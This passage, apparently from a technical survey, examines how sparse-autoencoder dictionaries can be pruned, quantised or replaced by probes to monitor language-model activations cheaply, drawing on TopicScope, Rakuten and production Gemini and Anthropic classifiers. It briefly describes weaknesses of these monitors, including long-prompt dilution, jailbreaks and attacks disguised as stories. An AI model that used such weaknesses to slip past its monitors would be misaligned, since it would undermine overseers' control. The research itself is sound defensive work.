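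Martin-Linares and Ling use the absolute value of this product, called gradient times activation, to build Distilled Matryoshka SAEs. Their aim is to find latents that remain useful when training starts again, and each cycle has four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a small group of latents, the core, contributes to every prefix's reconstruction.
2. Score the latents in the core and the innermost prefix by the 99th percentile of gradient times activation over a sample of tokens.
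3. Select the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy the encoder directions of that set into a new SAE as its core, freeze them, and start everything else afresh, including the whole decoder.

Seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 65,536 latents, produced a distilled core of 197 latents (0.3% of the dictionary). These were the latents selected in both of the last two cycles. As a check, one SAE was trained with this core and another with a random core of the same size. The random core became almost inactive during training, while the distilled core remained active.

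They then trained new SAEs around the 197 directions and evaluated them on SAEBench. These SAEs matched or outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, especially absorption and RAVEL, but their detection scores dropped sharply when few latents were active. The RAVEL result deserves the most weight because Chanin's audit found the test dependable.

Serving 197 latents would take about 0.9 million operations per token instead of 302 million, but these results don't show that 197 latents are enough. Both variants of the new SAEs have the full 65,536 latents, so serving them takes as much computation as before. The main variant applies BatchTopK only to latents outside the core, so any number of core latents can fire in addition. The second variant limits the whole dictionary and showed similar trends. Neither variant was trained to reconstruct activations from the core alone.

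The selection rule also excludes rare concepts. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, however strong its effect when it fires. Latents outside the core and innermost prefix weren't candidates. The scores had no natural cutoff, since selecting more latents kept improving the reconstruction up to 100% of the total score. The selected set also depended on the number of active latents, and only settings of 160 and 320 kept many of the same latents from cycle to cycle.

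An operator could adapt the score by averaging only over tokens on which the latent fires, or by choosing the text used to compute it. Gao and colleagues used the same product with hand-written prompts to find latents for profanity and child sexual content in a GPT-2 SAE with 131,072 latents. Even so, a latent's effect on the next token is a questionable guide to whether a monitor needs it. A latent that indicates the user is probably a child may barely change the next token, yet be the reason for running the SAE.

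Pruning latents by direct scores for usefulness also has drawbacks. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores each latent on how well it matches a concept and how well it steers the model, then deletes the lowest-scoring ones. This worsens reconstruction because latents that are hard to interpret can still carry information. The method therefore freezes the remaining latents and trains an additional module to recover what the deleted ones contributed, which offsets part of the saving from pruning.

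### Zeroing weights instead of latents

Another form of pruning keeps every latent but sets many individual weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, did this to Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used WANDA, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Half of the language model's own weights had already been set to zero in the same way. The table gives their results for the residual stream, with RAVEL averaged over six pairs of attributes.

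| Measure | Intact SAE | 25% of weights zeroed | 50% of weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 |
| Model's loss with the SAE spliced in | 3.234 | 3.219 | 3.297 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| RAVEL | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.682 |

Zeroing a quarter of the weights did almost no damage. Zeroing half raised FVU by about 29%, from 0.133 to 0.172. SAEs on the MLP output were more sensitive on RAVEL, where their average score fell from 0.571 with a quarter of the weights zeroed to 0.488 with half. On GPT-2 Small, zeroing even 90% of the weights raised the reconstruction error only slightly for the MLP output and the residual stream, but Gupte and colleagues didn't run the interpretability tests on that model.

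They report no gain in speed, and scattered zeros rarely provide one. A GPU's matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a block with zeros in random places takes as long as a full one. To skip the zeros, the program has to store the position of every remaining weight and fetch inputs from irregular places, which leaves the matrix units idle.

Storing the positions of the remaining weights can also use up the memory saved by removing the others. With 16 bits for each weight and 16 for its position, an encoder that keeps half its weights takes 302 MB, the same as the dense one, and an encoder that keeps three quarters takes 453 MB. One that keeps 10% would take about 60 MB, which could help with small batches if the SAE still worked well enough.

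Zeroed weights are easier to exploit when they follow a regular pattern. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Gupte and colleagues didn't report results for this pattern, which may do more damage because it gives less freedom in choosing which weights to zero. Deleting half of the latents halves computation and memory on any GPU, but those latents are lost completely. Zeroing weights keeps every latent but makes the pre-activations less accurate.

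### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation also keeps all the latents, but stores every weight with fewer bits. Research on quantisation and SAEs has often quantised the language model rather than the SAE. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), for example, holds the SAE fixed and measures how its features change when the model's weights lose precision. Goodfire's low-precision SAEs are closer to a quantised dictionary, but they were trained at low precision from the start.

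A rough calculation suggests how much rounding would disturb a finished SAE. If rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$, and the errors are independent, the error in a pre-activation has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\Delta\,\|x\|}{\sqrt{12}} .$$

In an encoder row of length 1 with 2,304 normally distributed weights, the largest weight is about 0.075. Eight-bit rounding with a separate scale for each row then gives $\Delta \approx 0.0006$ and an error of about $0.0002\,\|x\|$, which is 0.2% of a latent's pre-activation if that is $0.1\,\|x\|$. Four-bit rounding raises the error to about 3% of the same pre-activation, so many more latents near their thresholds would switch on or off. But it would shrink the encoder in the Gemma example to 76 MB, half its eight-bit size, plus a little for the scales.

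The constant offset that causes dead latents also increases rounding error, because it increases $\|x\|$ without increasing the part of the activation that differs between tokens. An operator can reduce this error by subtracting the average activation before the multiplication and adding its exact contribution to the encoder's bias. The operator can then check the result by running the original and rounded encoders on the same traffic and counting the tokens on which each important latent fires in only one of the two encoders.

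## How small can the dictionary be when the monitoring task is known?

An operator who knows what to look for can delete far more than dead and duplicate latents. If a service only has to detect legal advice or leaked phone numbers, the operator can use labelled examples to find the few latents that respond to such text and drop the rest. Researchers have tried keeping anywhere from a single latent to 150 per layer. An SAE this small does much the same arithmetic as a handful of linear probes, so the operator also has to check whether an ordinary probe would work better.

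### From a dictionary to a few detectors

Task-specific pruning takes four steps:

1. Run the full SAE on labelled text, some of which contains the concept.
2. Rank the latents by how differently they respond to text with and without the concept. The simplest rule compares their average values, as sparse probing does. Effect on the model's loss is a poorer guide for a monitor.
3. Keep the top $r$ latents and delete the rest.
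4. Train a small classifier on their $r$ values.

Let $S$ be the set of latents kept, $f_j(x)$ the value of latent $j$ on a token, and $a_j$ and $c$ the weights of a logistic regression. Each token then gets the score

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{j \in S} a_j f_j(x).$$

If the thresholds are fixed, the server can compute only these $r$ values, which takes $2dr$ operations per token. For 16 latents in the Gemma 2 2B example, that is about 74,000 operations, while one linear probe takes 4,608. Both are negligible compared with the model's computation.

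Each kept latent is a linear detector with a cutoff. A linear probe can use any direction, including a latent's encoder row, so it can make any yes-or-no decision a single latent can. Training the probe on enough representative examples should produce a direction at least as good as the latent's.

Several latents can each detect a different kind of text, whereas a single linear probe has to find one direction that works for all of them. For example, if one latent fires on phone numbers and another on street addresses, their thresholds keep each at zero on all other text. A classifier on 16 latents also has only 17 weights to learn, compared with 2,305 for a linear probe on the raw activations. This suggests that SAE latents should help most when labels are scarce.

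But choosing the latents requires labels too. Suppose the operator has five positive and five negative texts, and each of 65,536 latents fires on a random half of all texts. About 64 latents would then fire on all five positives and none of the negatives by chance. Real latents fire less often, so fewer would match this pattern by chance, but the search can still pick a latent unrelated to the concept.

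### Seven topics from 1,500 latents

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) applied this kind of pruning to TopicScope, a monitor that labels the topic of each token as a model writes. A telecom company could use it, for example, to detect that its billing assistant has started to give legal advice. The seven topics are enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, human resources and healthcare.

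TopicScope applies Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, with 16,384 latents each, to ten late layers of Gemma 3 1B or 4B. It keeps 150 latents per layer, or 1,500 out of 163,840. A small detector uses their values at the current and earlier tokens to assign each token a topic, because the topic is seldom clear from a single word such as "account". Mallagundla and Patel tried three detectors: a GRU, which updates a running summary after every token; ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses the last 379 tokens; and a small Transformer, which can use all the preceding text.

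GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the 10,000 training and test conversations and marked where each topic began and ended. Most conversations covered more than one topic. Mallagundla and Patel compared five inputs to the detectors:

- **Summation** keeps the latents with the largest total activation and ignores the labels.
- **F-statistic** keeps those whose averages differ most between topics, relative to their spread within a topic.
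- **Group lasso** trains a linear classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that drives most of them out.
- **Dynamic selection** keeps each token's own 150 strongest latents at every layer.
- **No SAE** gives the detector the raw activations of the ten layers.

The table shows macro-F1 on 1,500 test conversations. F1 combines the share of a topic's tokens that the detector finds with the share of the detector's labels for that topic that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the seven topics. Each cell lists the scores for the GRU, ConvNeXt and Transformer, in that order.

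| Input | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 94.5 / 96.2 / 94.3 | 87.4 / 92.4 / 91.8 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 / 96.2 / 95.7 | 96.4 / 95.5 / 95.0 |
| Group lasso | 96.8 / 96.3 / 95.5 | 96.3 / 95.5 / 94.9 |
| Dynamic | 96.1 / 97.3 / 94.0 | 92.4 / 97.1 / 94.0 |
| No SAE | 96.5 / 96.7 / 95.9 | 96.3 / 97.5 / 94.9 |

Even summation works well on the 1B model, but on the 4B model the GRU scores nine points lower with summation than with the F-statistic. The F-statistic and group lasso score within 0.4 points of each other everywhere, so an operator can use the F-statistic, which needs one pass over the data and no tuning. Raw activations do about as well as the best SAE input in most cases. Each detector comes from one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

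The 150 latents per layer are probably more than the task needs. With group lasso, zeroing the 75 least influential latents in a detector's most important layer reduced overlap, a stricter score than F1, by at most 0.8 points.

The detectors were also tested on text Gemma generated. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it is the same whether the model reads the text or generates it. With the F-statistic, group lasso or dynamic selection, the detectors assigned 90 to 98% of Gemma's tokens to a topic the prompt had asked for. With summation on the 4B model, the GRU did so for only 69%. This test had no token-level labels, so it doesn't measure whether the monitor detected a change of topic at the right place.

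### What TopicScope saves

Static selection fixes the set of latents in advance, so the server can keep only their encoder rows and delete the others. Dynamic selection requires all ten full encoders, because the server has to compute all 16,384 latents at every layer to find a token's 150 strongest.

Mallagundla and Patel measured size in parameters and did not time any of the monitors. They report that the selected rows have 1.73 million parameters on the 1B model and 3.84 million on the 4B model, against 378 million and 839 million for the ten whole SAEs. Half of those larger totals are decoder weights, which a monitor can leave out. The selected rows have about 218 times fewer weights than the whole SAEs, but only about 109 times fewer than the encoders alone.

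They also report that detectors on raw activations need several times as many parameters to match the SAE version. Their detector sizes leave out the encoder rows, which the SAE version needs to run. The table adds these rows for Gemma 3 4B.

| Input | Encoder weights | GRU, total | ConvNeXt, total | Transformer, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static selection | 3.84 million | 5.9 million | 7.4 million | 5.2 million |
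| No SAE | None | 20.7 million | 9.7 million | 7.6 million |
| Dynamic selection | 419 million | 462 million | 436 million | 434 million |

The static version is still the smallest, but it is much smaller only with the GRU. The static and raw versions each add about 0.5% or less to a model with about four billion weights, so size gives an operator little reason to prefer one over another. Dynamic selection adds more than 10%. With ConvNeXt on the 4B model, it beat the F-statistic by 1.6 points but scored slightly below raw activations, which need no encoder.

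A small monitor doesn't require an SAE. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) read the model's own MLP neurons, which the forward pass computes anyway. Detecting that a model was about to skip a tool it needed took one or two neurons, detecting an unnecessary call took 2 to 16, and detecting wrong arguments took about 128. These detectors matched or beat dense probes that used 23 to 627 times as many inputs. When the classifier could use thousands of neurons, random neurons from the same layers did almost as well as selected ones. A good score from a small set therefore doesn't prove that its members represent the concept. A comparison with 150 random latents per layer would have made TopicScope's results easier to interpret.

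### Do SAE latents beat ordinary probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they selected the latents whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those latents' values at the last token. They compared the results with those of five methods trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

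Most of their tests measured how much a practitioner who already had those five methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They then compared the two choices on new data by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
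|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Best on validation data in 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

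SAE probes did not show the expected advantage with few labels. They sometimes did better on individual tasks, but a practitioner could not reliably predict which ones.

The classifier may have failed under distribution shift because it relied on latents that matched the labels only by accident, or because the right latents did not fire on the altered text. To test for accidental matches, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC by 0.052 on a task about questions and answers and by 0.024 on one about the phrase "living room". For the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, they report a 0.077 increase after pruning but conclude that the task needs all eight latents, so the change was probably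 a decrease.

Pruning recovered little of the performance lost in the shift, and the "living room" task shows why. Its best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. Choosing other latents cannot fix this if none of them covers the missing cases.

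Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the same weakness in March 2025 when detecting harmful requests. Linear probes on raw activations worked almost perfectly, even when the requests used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that the probes had not seen in training. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on new jailbreaks. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those on raw activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

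One objection, raised in the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), is that these comparisons use the same layer for every task. A concept might need only a few latents at one layer and many at another, and a badly chosen layer would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one. TopicScope avoids this problem by reading ten layers, but its SAE inputs didn't consistently beat raw activations.

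### The Rakuten detector

The best evidence for SAE latents comes from a commercial system. The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers could not train on real customers' data, so they had to train the detector on synthetic messages, and it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

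Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the version that Rakuten deployed after the tests. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the agent's main model. An SAE encoder with 32,768 latents, used without its decoder, processes the activations from layer 12, and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) labels every token. Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs to guard a language model.

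On real messages, the SAE version found considerably more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did. Goodfire also tried attention probes, which learn which tokens to weigh most. These came closer to the SAE version but still lost more accuracy than it did when moved from synthetic to real data.

The cost figures support probes in general more than SAEs in particular. The SAE detector cost a tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and one five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Goodfire notes that probes on raw activations save just as much, because the saving comes from using a small model. The SAE detector had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for prompting Llama 3.1 8B directly. This shows that the activations contain information missing from the prompted model's answers, but not whether SAE latents work better than raw activations.

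Rakuten's detector is also not a pruned dictionary. When it runs, it keeps the strongest latents across each stretch of text, so an operator would have to convert it to fixed thresholds before pruning. Pruning would save little anyway, because the encoder has about 134 million weights, under 2% of the eight-billion-parameter model that has to run before it.

Goodfire was surprised by the advantage over other probes and offers several explanations. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than those tested in earlier studies. The task labels tokens rather than whole prompts. Much of the text is Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support, and on English alone the raw probes did better on synthetic data. The dictionary was also only eight times as wide as the activation, which may have kept features from splitting into narrower ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found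 that width had little effect on SAE probes, but they compared widths only under standard conditions, where narrow latents do less harm.

A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, performed as well as the SAE detector when a match had to cover the exact text, and better when partial matches counted. Goodfire still prefers probes because a company that already runs the second model for its probes can add a detector for another kind of data at almost no cost, without retraining the existing ones.

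### Probe or latents?

For a known concept, most of the evidence favours an ordinary probe. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) takes this position. According to Mallagundla and Patel, Goodfire's September 2026 guide to SAEs also recommends against using one for a concept chosen beforehand.

The Rakuten result comes from one task at one company, but it is a reason to test SAE latents when the training data differ a lot from real traffic. Developers of monitors often face this mismatch because examples of the worst behaviour are rare or private. An operator can run the test with little effort by training both kinds of detector on the same synthetic data, comparing them on a small set of real examples, and keeping the one that misses fewer.

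Latents are also easier to inspect. A classifier on 16 latents comes with a description of each one, whereas a weight vector over 2,304 coordinates has no obvious meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation could separate AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts in that dataset usually ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space, so a detector trained on them would partly be detecting full stops. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens and looking at where it fired most. Inspection therefore doesn't require an SAE, but latents with ready-made descriptions make it quicker.

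Automatic descriptions of latents can be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. An operator who pruned by description would have deleted an almost perfect detector. Before discarding a latent as irrelevant, the operator should read the text it fires on and measure the effect of removing it.

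### What runs in production

The main AI companies that have described activation monitors in 2026 use probes on raw activations. Google DeepMind runs them in the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model to classify the request. The probe chosen for further tests had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

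How a probe combined its scores across tokens strongly affected how many attacks it missed. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, some close to a million tokens, because the few harmful tokens barely changed the average. The chosen probe takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and missed 3%. A monitor that averages SAE latents over a long conversation would have the same problem as the linear probe. None of the methods was robust to jailbreaks, and the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

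Probes also work well as a first stage. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no added computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a larger classifier. This system used less than a fortieth of the computation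 of their single large classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) reports about 1% added compute, down from 23.7% for the first version. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses small classifiers to select what a slower reasoning model will assess.

Copying activations out of the model adds very little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the delay on a seven-billion-parameter model, not counting the probe itself, and found that it was too small to detect for a single sequence and 0.067% for a batch of eight. In a two-stage system, the second stage therefore accounts for most of the compute. Replacing a linear probe with 16 encoder rows would hardly change the total, but a first stage that sends fewer harmless requests to the second would reduce it.

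### Finding problems that nobody named

A monitor pruned to a task can detect only what its labels describe. TopicScope has no label for "none of these", so it must assign every token one of its seven topics. When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into the test responses, the detectors mostly labeled them general news. A drop in the detector's confidence could reveal the inserted text in many cases, but with dynamic selection, ConvNeXt was about as confident on the jokes as on real topics. If users start asking a billing assistant for something its developers did not anticipate, such a monitor may give those requests one of its existing labels.

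The full dictionary can help here because its latents don't depend on anyone's list of concerns. Like a truncated dictionary, it only needs to run on a random sample of the traffic. The server runs a small set of probes and selected latents on every token and stores the sample's raw activations, which a separate machine later encodes with the full dictionary.

Suppose a service handles a million 1,000-token conversations a day and keeps 1% of them, or 10 million tokens. Whole conversations are a better sample than scattered tokens because a reviewer needs the context. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the activations for these tokens take up 46 GB. Encoding them with 65,536 latents takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or ten seconds on a chip that sustains 300 trillion operations per second. All 26 layers would take about four and a half minutes and 1.2 TB.

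The operator can then look for latents whose activity has changed. If a latent normally fires in 100 of the 10,000 sampled conversations, a day with 160 is very unlikely to be chance, even among 65,536 latents. A looser test that raised a false alarm for one latent in 1,000 would give a reviewer about 66 to check every day, which is too many. The operator can also use this test to compare conversations that users complained about with the rest.

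When a reviewer finds a real problem this way, it becomes a known concept. The operator can then collect labelled examples, train a probe for it, and add the probe to the live set, which adds 4,608 operations per token.

Sampling is slow to find rare problems. One that affects one conversation in 10,000 would appear in the sample about once a day, so collecting ten examples could take ten days. Problems that the dictionary has no latent for won't show up at all, which is a reason to store raw activations rather than codes, although activations take more space. A new dictionary or probe can run on old activations, whereas old codes contain only what the old dictionary could represent.

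The live set, like a list of dead latents, needs checking whenever the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test monitors only on the model they were built for. After an update, the operator can rerank the full dictionary's latents on the labelled examples and check whether those in the live set still rank highest.
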